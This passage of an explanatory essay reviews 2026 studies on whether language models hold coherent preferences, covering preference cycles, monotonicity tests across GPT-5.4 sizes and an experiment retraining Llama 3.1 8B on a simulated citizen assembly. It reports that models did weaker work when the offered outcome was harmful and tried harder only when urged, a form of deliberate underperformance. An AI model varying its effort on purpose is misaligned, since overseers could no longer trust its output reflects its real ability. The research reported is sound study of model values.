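Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether inconsistent answers are just noise around a single ranking. If they are, and the noise is the same for every item, a model that chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should choose A over C at least 60% of the time. All seven models they tested broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. Unequal noise, which Mazeika and colleagues allow for, could explain some of these failures, but it could not produce a true cycle. GPT-OSS 20B had such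 a cycle. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model switches between several coherent rankings. If it used the orders ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, it would favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. But some models also seemed to need several rankings to compare the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order. Several rankings may therefore reflect patchy knowledge as much as divided values.

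Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing A should never fall as A gets better. On average, models met this condition in only 59.5% of cases, although they ranked the seven versions correctly 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly. In one family of OpenAI models, the largest was not the most coherent:

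| Model | Condition met without reasoning first | Condition met with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. A model with a 92% chance of avoiding a dip at each of the six steps would pass only 61% of the time. The test is also lenient in one respect, since a model that ignores the improvements altogether passes. Reasoning did not help every model. With it, the score of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that coherence grows with scale.

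A coherent ranking might also fail to motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and used them to predict held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was the best. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer favoured the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When a model was urged to make an effort, judges favoured its work 76.8% of the time.

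The models may not have believed the sponsor was real. But their work got worse when the offer was to fund something harmful, so they did respond to some consequences. Desires should have moved the models to write better, and their rankings of outcomes did not, so the rankings may be closer to opinions about which outcomes are better.

### Why coherence would not justify a model's values

Perfectly coherent preferences can still be bad. Reversing all of the thirsty agent's utilities left it just as consistent, and reversing the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted would not make them less consistent either. Their measure of coherence therefore cannot distinguish a model that prefers less global poverty from one that prefers more.

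Agreement between models is better evidence, but only if they reached their views independently. Suppose each of ten judges is twice as likely to approve a good policy as a bad one. If they judge independently and all approve, the odds that the policy is good rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds only double. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that large models agree because they learned from much the same text, which would make them more like the judges who copied. The training text also explains a trend with scale, because larger models reproduce its patterns more accurately, whether the values in it are wise or foolish.

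Further training can also change a model's preferences. In another experiment, the same researchers used a language model to simulate an assembly of American citizens, then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the assembly's answers to 10,196 questions. On questions it had not seen, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The method trains a model to match whatever answers the trainer supplies, so it could also be used to give a model Caligula's preferences.
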